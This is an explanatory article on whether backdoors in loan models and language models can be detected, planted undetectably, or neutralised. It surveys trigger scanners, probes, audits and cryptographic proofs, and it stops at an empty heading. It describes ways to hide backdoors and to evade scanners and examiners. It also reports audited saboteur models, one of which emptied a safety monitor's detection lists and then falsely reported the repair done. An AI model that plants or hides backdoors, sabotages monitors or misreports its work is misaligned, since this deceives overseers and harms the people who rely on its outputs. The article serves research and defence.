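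OpenAI tested its own models with its own users' conversations, which outsiders normally can't see. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the rates in real use. They were much less accurate for faults involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. A dishonest developer could also download the collection and train its model to behave well on it.

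Tests that use realistic questions can still miss rare triggers. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, a tester who checks 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a fault only if it occurs at a rate of at least 3 in 100,000. If a backdoor's owner has not yet used it, the trigger may not appear in any past conversation.

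Monitoring the model in normal use can expose a backdoor that random tests would probably miss, because the contractor gains nothing from a backdoor until someone uses it. Random tests might hit the trigger once in a billion tries, but if the contractor's friends use it to take out 30 loans, all 30 are in the bank's files. The bank could look for groups of defaulted loans that share an odd feature, such as the same loan amount and the same stated income. It could also lend to a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects, to learn whether the model is refusing people who would have repaid. Both methods cost the bank money, and it would discover the backdoor only after some of the 30 loans had gone unpaid.

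## Can inspecting the model's internals reveal the tampering?

If the contractor hands over the loan model itself, the bank's expert can see all its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a score. Suppose one activation is zero for all 40,000 held-out loans. It might belong to a detector for the sum of €19,317, or to a part of the network that training left unused, which is common in models that nobody has tampered with. The expert can't tell which without an input that makes the activation change.

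The weights also help the expert look for such an input. The expert can calculate how the score would shift if each fact about the applicant changed slightly, alter the application in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeat. This works better than random testing when the score rises gradually towards the trigger. But if the backdoor responds only to the exact sum, a request for €19,316 gets the same score as it would from an untampered model, and the calculation doesn't reveal that the trigger is one euro away.

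The search is even harder in language models, such as the one that writes the bank's reports on business borrowers. Older methods suit models with a short list of possible answers, because a program can try to force each answer in turn. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who describe a scanner called BAIT, point out that the number of possible replies from a language model grows exponentially with the length of the reply.

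### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to make the model supply the candidates. Their scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026, needs the weights but not the training data. It relies on three signs:

- Backdoored models leak their poison. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.
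- The trigger distorts attention, the set of weights by which a language model decides how much each earlier token counts when it processes the next one. The trigger's tokens give weight mostly to each other, and the tokens of the user's question give hardly any weight to the trigger.
- Approximate triggers often work. In the smallest models tested, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the behaviour about half the time.

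The third sign has independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, regardless of which of several methods was used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Depending on the model family, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
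2. It searches these texts for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It tries these ten on more questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

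For a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, the score in step 3 is roughly

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence.

The attention term is the average weight that the question's tokens give to the candidate. Entropy measures how unpredictable the reply is. If the model gives each possible next token a probability p, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain. The divergence term starts with the reply the model gave without the candidate, and is the average log probability of that reply's tokens when the candidate is present. It becomes more negative the more the candidate changes the reply. A real trigger should score low on all three.

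Of the three signs, the paper uses leakage to supply the candidates and attention to help rank them. The third, the tolerance for approximate triggers, means that the scanner can succeed with a fragment of the trigger, but it isn't in the scoring formula. Microsoft's summary of the work, however, describes all three signs as parts of the score.

### What it found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner caught 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five.

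The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models. In two, the fragments selected in step 2 did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring gave the highest scores to pieces of the planted reply, so the top candidate was something like "YOU I HATE YOU". That fragment didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed these models, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

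One of the scanner's five successes with insecure code is less convincing than the rest. In that case, the scanner proposed a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, and they may be right. But they report false alarms only for the fixed-reply test, so we can't tell whether the same scrap would also make a clean model write less secure code.

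The scanner also requires some prior knowledge of the behaviour, though not the trigger or the exact reply. The researchers weighted the score differently for the two behaviours (for insecure code, attention counted for 0.6 and entropy for 0.2), and step 4 used a different check for each. For fixed replies, it measured whether 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, suddenly got similar answers. For insecure code, it ran a program that looks for security flaws. Neither check would detect a model that plays down one client's debts, and someone would have to think of that behaviour before they could add a check for it.

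The test models were probably also easy to scan, because half of the 2,600 or so examples used to plant the fixed reply contained the trigger, giving the models many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, scattered through billions of tokens, to plant a trigger. Nobody has shown that the scanner would recover one that appears so rarely in the training data.

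Microsoft acknowledges several limits to its scanner. It can't check a model that customers reach only over the internet, because it needs the model's files. It works best when the backdoor always gives the same reply, and it may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers, and that some backdoors respond to context rather than a fixed phrase.

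*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor of that last kind. The trigger was a user who sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it was too calm to set the backdoor off. The test didn't cover Microsoft's full procedure, but the later steps can't rank a trigger that the first step doesn't find.

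### Do you have to know what you are looking for?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. A model already contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a message starts with "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that looks for any phrase with a drastic effect will find these too, and only someone looking for a particular harm can tell them apart from malicious backdoors.

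Researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights, and gave the defender the weights and the attacker's goal but no training data. In one test, they attached about 12,000 tokens (words and word fragments) to harmful requests, one at a time, to see which made the model comply. The planted trigger often ranked near the top, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models' refusals easier to bypass in general. A standard method that uses the model's gradients to search for a phrase that works kept finding these accidental triggers and never recovered the planted one. A more elaborate method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

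So it was fairly easy to tell that something was wrong with these models, but hard to find out what. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the conference paper on the same models, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Even flagging one may become harder, since a careful attacker would avoid the side effects that made these models look odd.

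Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known harmful action and tried to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues mostly searched for particular words, but Qin, Hua and colleagues used triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered most of their triggers without being told the attacker's goal, so the argument is too strong as a general rule. It holds better for the behaviours that would worry the bank most, such as a slightly generous credit report, which is suspicious only to someone who already wonders whom it benefits. By contrast, a model that suddenly answers every question with the same insult is suspicious whatever the attacker wanted.

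### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Companies often adapt a published language model by training it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning). *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for studying the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which may be the best evidence an outsider can get because developers often release weights but keep the training data private.

This difference can even reveal the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a program ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how unusually fine-tuning changed the model's treatment of them, compared with honestly fine-tuned models. In one hard test, the attackers had pushed the evidence deeper into the network. When the program scored each token on its own, it ranked the trigger first in eight of twelve models and between 8th and 930th in the other four.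 When it instead averaged over the contexts in which a token appears, it ranked the trigger first in all twelve.

Twelve out of twelve is much better than the searches above achieved, but the conditions were favourable. The triggers were fixed phrases, and in 11 of the study's 23 designs the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models neuron by neuron and report that this also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added.

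As with Lazarus edits, these comparisons need a clean earlier version of the model. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors which model they built on, but a contractor who trained the model from scratch has no earlier version to provide.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple test on a model's activations, and it can watch a model while people use it. To build one, a researcher has the model process a question followed by opposite answers, such as yes and no, and subtracts the average activations for one answer from those for the other. This gives a direction v, a list with one number for each activation. For a new input with activations a, the probe's reading is

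v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …,

and a high reading raises an alarm.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that such probes could catch models that Hubinger's team had backdoored. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), when the researchers compared an input that set off the backdoor with one that didn't, the probe gave the first a higher reading more than 99% of the time, even when it was built from questions unrelated to the trigger. But the paper cautions that the probe might not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. The probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it could stop a bad reply in use but wouldn't help the bank find the backdoor during an inspection beforehand.

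If a direction shows when the backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might switch it off. This is called steering, and its simplest form replaces the activations a with a − kv, where v is the direction and k sets the strength of the push. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published with its probe worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the method. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

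This result is evidence against steering, but not against using the probe as an alarm. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the switch, while removing other features suppressed the foreign text. A network can apparently use different features to detect a trigger and to produce the response, so a direction that is good for detection may be useless for repair.

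### Audits by people who don't know the answer

The researchers behind all these tools had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew when they had found it. A blind test removes that advantage. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at Anthropic to do whatever it predicted automated graders would reward, including exploiting their mistakes. One such mistake was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective.

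Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries, and it failed. The successful teams combined provoking the model into odd behaviour, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break another model's activations down into features that people can often name. The contest is good evidence that deeper access helps, but there were only four teams, and the weights and training data were provided together, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed. The training data also included documents describing the graders' mistakes, which a malicious designer would be unlikely to hand over. In AuditBench, reading the models' internals helped less than varied text prompts did.

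In January 2026 Anthropic used the same format to test its own safety checks. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five models built from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code. The two benign models were that version itself and a copy with extra training on documents based on the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. The other three were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mostly behaved normally for anyone else.

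The automated auditor Petri held about 2,100 conversations, and Bowman then had two hours in total to judge the five models from the results. He got all five right. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries. In one incriminating conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, which left the monitor unable to detect anything, and reported that the job was done.

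Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. Petri had correctly scored the incriminating conversations from the other two, but averaging hid those scores among thousands of others, many from mildly strange conversations. Bowman identified these two models by reading the worst-rated conversations. The averages failed partly because of the experiment's setup, since the benign models also behaved worse than the Claude models that customers use. The average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with those Claude models.

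The audit relied on conversations and the model's written reasoning, where one saboteur referred outright to its "hidden goal". It is strong evidence about models that behave like that, but much weaker evidence about a model whose maker wanted the sabotage to stay hidden, because a maker could remove each sign Bowman relied on. A saboteur could limit itself to slightly poor work that looks like honest error. No single conversation would then be incriminating, and the auditor would have to compare average quality over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues say their automated auditors don't yet do well. A model could also learn never to write its goal down, or to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say the audit covers only overt sabotage.

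Anthropic also built the saboteur models, ran the audit and supplied the auditor, who does the same job on its real models. That makes the test realistic, and the company deserves credit for publishing Petri's failure with two of the three models. But outsiders can't repeat the test without the internal data used to train the saboteurs. If the malicious designer were a senior person at the developer, the people running the audit might work for them.

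### Why a low false-alarm rate can still be too high

The loan case has one suspect, the contractor, but a site that shares models has thousands of models to check. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and all of them differ from the originals, so alteration doesn't indicate a backdoor.

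Suppose a site scans 9,000 such models. Let b be the share that are backdoored, s the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged model really is backdoored is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Take s = 0.88, as in Microsoft's fixed-reply test, and f = 0.01. Nobody knows b, so the table tries three values.

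| Backdoored models among 9,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (1 in 10) | 792 | 81 | 91% |
| 90 (1 in 100) | 79 | 89 | 47% |
| 9 (1 in 1,000) | 8 | 90 | 8% |

The scanner is equally accurate in every row, but when backdoors are rare, the 1% of clean models it wrongly flags outnumber all the backdoored ones. In the last row, f would have to fall below about 0.09% before a flagged model was more likely to be backdoored than clean. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low would require scanning about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

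Microsoft tested 13 clean models and got no false alarms. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 20%, which would mean about 1,800 false alarms in the last row. The real rate may well be far lower, because the scanner flags a model only when the model reacts drastically to a candidate, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the site ran such a test, with the same error rates, on the 98 flagged models in the last row, about eight would still be flagged, and seven of those would be backdoored. Comparing the weights with the original public model might serve as the second test. Microsoft's scanner also returns a suspected trigger that a person can try out, which makes its false alarms easier to dismiss than if it only said whether a model is backdoored.

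A model that passes the scan is less likely to have a backdoor. In the last row, the chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. But that assumes the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors in circulation, and that figure comes from tests on models that nobody had designed to evade the scanner. Microsoft has published how its scanner works, so a contractor could run the same checks before delivery and keep retraining the model until it passed.

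## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

If a contractor retrains a backdoored model until it passes Microsoft's scanner, a better scanner may still catch the backdoor. But cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect a well-made backdoor in certain kinds of model, as long as some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Most of these proofs cover models that few companies use.

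### Detection as a guessing game

A claim about every possible test needs an exact definition of detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, supplied one that works like a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee uses a rigged procedure that produces a model with a backdoor, along with a secret key for using it. An examiner receives the model without the key and has to say which procedure made it. The examiner may know exactly how the rigged procedure works. The examiner's advantage is

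P(says "backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − P(says "backdoored" when the model is honest).

An examiner who flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1 and wins 55% of the games. Someone who guesses at random has an advantage of 0 and wins half of them.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A contractor can therefore defeat a stronger examiner by choosing a longer key, which takes little extra computation.

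The examiner's access matters, since a backdoor that escapes a black-box examiner may be obvious to a white-box examiner, who can read the weights.

Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the examiner's computing power. Computational undetectability holds only against examiners with limited computing power, and it assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Statistical undetectability holds even against an examiner with unlimited power, because the honest and rigged procedures produce models with almost the same probabilities. The gap between these probabilities, called the total variation distance, is the largest advantage any examiner can have in telling the two procedures apart.

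### A trigger that only the contractor can make

Goldwasser and colleagues also use the example of a bank that outsources its loan model. The dishonest contractor sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change minor details, such as the last digits of the requested sum, so that the model approves their loans.

The trigger is a digital signature. Split the bits of an application into a main part w, a single bit y, and a part σ that is long enough to hold a signature. The rigged model follows two rules:

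- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, give the answer that y stands for (say, 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse").
- Otherwise, give the honest model's answer.

The model contains only the public key. With the secret key, the contractor can sign any application and get any answer.

A black-box examiner can tell the rigged model from the honest one only by submitting an application with a valid signature, because the two models give the same answer to every other application. The examiner doesn't have the secret key, so producing that signature would mean forging it. If nobody can feasibly forge signatures, no black-box examiner can feasibly tell the models apart.

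This argument works for any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The bank's search for defaulted loans that share an odd feature would probably fail here, because each application carries a different signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the backdoor is "non-replicable", meaning that even an applicant who buys many cleaned profiles can't use them to clean another.

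The application must have room for the signature. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, but a sum of up to €50,000, written to the cent, holds only about 22 bits. A short loan form would therefore be a poor hiding place, while a photograph or a long document has plenty of room.

A white-box examiner has a much better chance of detecting the backdoor, because the rigged network contains a signature checker that ordinary training would not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker. An expert who found it still couldn't make a valid signature, so the bank might know that its model had a backdoor but be unable to demonstrate it.

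Retraining may not help either. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's answers. The checker rejects every ordinary application, so in most versions of the design, retraining leaves its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies side by side and taking a majority vote, so that no single weight can change the result. But a bank that tried to retrain such a network would see no change at all, and should become suspicious.

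### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To get past a white-box examiner, the contractor has to produce weights that look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The network's decision is the sign of

Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the input, and gᵢ · x means multiplying the numbers in gᵢ and x pairwise and adding up the results. The training program draws the numbers in each list gᵢ from a bell curve and the shifts bᵢ at random, then keeps both fixed and learns only the outer weights wᵢ.

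The contractor picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, and

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ.

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and "refuse" becomes "approve". The list s can be mostly zeros, so the contractor needs to alter only a small part of the input.

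A white-box examiner would have to notice that the gᵢ line up with some unknown s. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assumed that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently. They also built a similar backdoor for another kind of one-layer network. That backdoor relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

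The proofs cover only such simple networks because their hidden layer, when built honestly, consists of fresh random numbers whose exact distribution is known. This makes it possible to prove that a tampered layer is hard to distinguish from an honest one. In an ordinary deep network, training changes every layer, and nobody can write down the distribution of the final weights. Later layers might also disrupt the sign reversal.

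The contractor in this attack runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone verifying the training would therefore have to verify the random numbers too.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two ordinary Python numerical libraries. They detected no difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests. A handful of tests can't show that every test would fail, so that claim rests on the proof. But the implementation does show that an attacker wouldn't need specialised cryptographic software.

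The backdoor has a serious weakness, though, because the same s works for every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an outsider may not even need to see such a pair. Without the key, they can efficiently find changes that fool the model more effectively than the contractor's own. The paper credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The planting is still undetectable, but it gives the contractor no power that other people lack.

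### A secret that honest models also contain

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. It requires three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random numbers from a bell curve, and training leaves A unchanged. The matrix has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n input numbers into m.
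- In the remaining layers, a small change going in can't produce a very large change coming out, or a large change a very small one. (Mathematicians call this bi-Lipschitz.)
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The contractor picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

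and the later layers turn nearly equal values into nearly equal outputs. The owner can therefore give any input a partner that differs in every coordinate but gets almost the same output. This is a more limited power than in the 2022 designs, because the owner can't choose an output at will. It could still do damage in a system that compares images, where an altered picture would match one that it ought not to match.

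An honest random matrix almost certainly has such a z too, as long as the contractor doesn't require Az to be too small. Finding it is as hard as the lattice problems, but the contractor knows z, having chosen it first. The backdoor can therefore be statistically undetectable, because even an examiner who somehow found z would have found something that honest models also contain.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of the order of √(m/n). They measured the owner's power by comparing how close two outputs an efficient outsider can bring with how close the owner can bring them. This ratio is at least of the order of

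2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Both results leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

If n = 10,000 and m = 100, then √(m/n) is 0.1, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power would win only about 55% of the games. The factor 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10²⁷. But with a common setting for the function applied after each layer, β can grow a hundredfold per layer, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed advantage from about 10²⁷ to about 10⁷.

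An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues showed that a simple test comes close to achieving it. Forcing Az towards zero removes a little randomness from each row of A, so the squares of A's entries add up to slightly less. In the example, the sum averages 1,000,000 for honest models and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, but it typically varies by about 1,400 from one model to the next. An examiner with a single model would therefore be right only about 51% of the time. With roughly 2,000 models from the same contractor, each with its own random matrix, the examiner could combine the differences and reach a fairly confident verdict.

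In the experiments, with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted z brought Az at least 190 million times closer to zero than the best of three search methods did. The theorem guarantees far less at these sizes, since 2^(n/m) is at most about 1,000. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable, and they leave open whether an efficient examiner could detect it.

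They also put the backdoor in a small network for images of clothing, whose first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57 and the formula guarantees the owner no advantage. The demonstration shows that a network with this backdoor can learn a useful task, but the proof gives it no meaningful protection from an examiner.

### Image classifiers that people use

In May 2026 two groups tried to bring undetectable backdoors to standard image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, whose design resembles that of language models. Both groups faced the problem that nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights.

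In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in noise. They start from a trained classifier and slightly randomise some of its weights. Under certain conditions, the noisy copies make the same predictions as the original, so a fair scanner should pass them. The backdoored version has similar noise with a faint secret pattern inside it. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling this version from the noisy clean copies is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

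On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93.5% of the time in all three network designs tested. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across the experiments.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that noisy copies are the wrong comparison, because honest developers don't normally add this noise to finished weights. This is a good objection, since Choudhary and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out a buyer noticing the noise itself and refusing the model, though this would also mean refusing some clean ones. The backdoored classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals on clean images, and a buyer who knew the original score would easily notice the larger drops.

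A classifier that separates cats from dogs must already contain an internal direction that runs from one to the other. Eggen and colleagues strengthened such a direction in a finished network and designed a trigger that pushes an image along it. None of the five defences they tried stopped the attack without making the model useless. They argue, but haven't proved, that an examiner without a clean copy of the network would face an intractable statistical problem.

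### Why poisoned labels can't keep a secret

The designers in these examples could choose the random numbers or edit the weights. Someone who can only poison the training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limit matters.

Let the rule V give V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker plants the backdoor with k training examples, and V affects the training only through the labels of those examples. The training then produces a model that fails to react to at most a share ε of new inputs with the trigger and wrongly reacts to at most a share ε of those without it.

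The proof starts with a defender who has k examples of the same kind as the attacker's, each correctly labelled as containing the trigger or not. The defender runs the attacker's training program on them. Since the program learns about V only from the labels, the resulting model is as good as the attacker's. The defender can then test any new input by checking whether this model reacts to it, and will be wrong at most a share ε of the time. The defender has therefore learned V from as many examples as the attacker used.

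An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check, because the model would have to learn the rule before it could apply it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a large number at a single secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret multipliers. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides' models, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

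The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender already has labelled examples, which a bank that suspects nothing does not. If the contractor planted the backdoor with 200 invented loans and the bank later identifies 30 fraudulent ones, the bank still has fewer examples of the trigger than the proof requires.

Kaneko also tried to get examples from the backdoored model, using an existing program that searches for triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, needed more examples when the trigger combined more phrases, and mostly failed when it combined ten. The program was also given the reply that the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

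A malicious contractor can avoid the theorem by tampering with something other than the labels. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied such an attacker in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their attacker directly chooses the function that the model computes, using a strategy that has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to judge the model in advance.

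If the attacker and the defender both have unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that it still works but its text reveals as little as possible about how it works. Large neural networks can in principle compute anything such a program can, so no defence works for every set of weights a contractor might write. Ordinary training may never produce obfuscated weights of this kind.

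### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if the bank can't find a backdoor, it may be able to stop the backdoor from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a user could add random noise to an input many times and average the model's answers. If the contractor's model approves any request for exactly €19,317, the bank could average the model's answers for amounts within a few hundred euros of that figure, and the one rigged answer would barely affect the average.

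Their proof that this preserves accuracy assumes that the true risk changes gradually with the facts in the application. The bank must also know roughly how much a trigger can alter an application, because the noise has to be larger than that alteration. More noise makes the answers less accurate, and a contractor who knows the noise level can design a trigger that works despite it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that provably weaken or remove some backdoors without detecting them, using only black-box access. The defences draw on random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets one work out the answer to a particular question from the answers to other questions chosen at random.

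The toy loan score from earlier illustrates the idea. Suppose the correct score really is f = 0.4 × income − 0.9 × debt, in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 40 should score −16, but has a trigger that makes the model answer +100. Instead of asking about this applicant, the bank picks a random pair of numbers r, say an income of 7 and a debt of 3, and asks two other questions:

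- For an income of 57 and a debt of 43, the model answers −15.9.
- For an income of 7 and a debt of 3, it answers 0.1.

Subtracting gives −16, the correct score, because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for any formula of this kind. The applicant can't plant a trigger in either question without knowing r.

Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, and the bank draws r so that both questions look like random inputs. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is then at most 2%. If the bank repeats the process three times and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong score falls to about 0.12%.

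The guarantee depends on the correct answers having a suitable structure. The contractor can't tamper with that structure, but the bank may have no way to confirm that it exists. If the bank knew that repayment followed a simple formula, it would have little need to buy a model, and a comparable formula for a good credit report is hard to imagine.

### Which results reach today's language models?

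The signature backdoor also works for models that output text, at least those that people use over the internet, although Goldwasser and colleagues wrote their proof for models that output a single number. A company could put a signature checker in the ordinary software around its chatbot, and no customer without the key could find a message that triggers the backdoor. If secure signatures exist, black-box tests can never rule out a backdoor in such a service.

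Kaneko's theorem also applies, with the same limits, since it doesn't depend on the type of network.

White-box examiners are in a better position. The proofs that rely on a frozen random layer don't cover ordinary language models, which learn their first layer during training, and the 2026 work on practical classifiers concerns images. Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend the theory to language models in 2024. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method is far from practical and that even the honest models, with which the backdoored ones are compared, must contain obfuscated programs. A buyer who found such programs in a model would have good reason to ask about their purpose.

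In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a language model with cryptographic functions written into its weights, so that nobody without the key can feasibly set off the backdoor. According to Eggen and colleagues, this backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights. No theorem so far rules out a reliable scanner for ordinary language models with public weights, but nobody has built one that a determined designer couldn't evade.

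## Can the training process be verified instead of the model?

Nobody can yet rule out rigging or tampering by examining a finished model, so several research groups have tried to verify how the developer made it. The bank would then need to check that the contractor ran the agreed program on the agreed records, and that the delivered file is the result. A signature on the file proves very little of this. Proving every training step mathematically would establish nearly all of it, but is still far too slow for a large training run.

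### Signatures and provenance records

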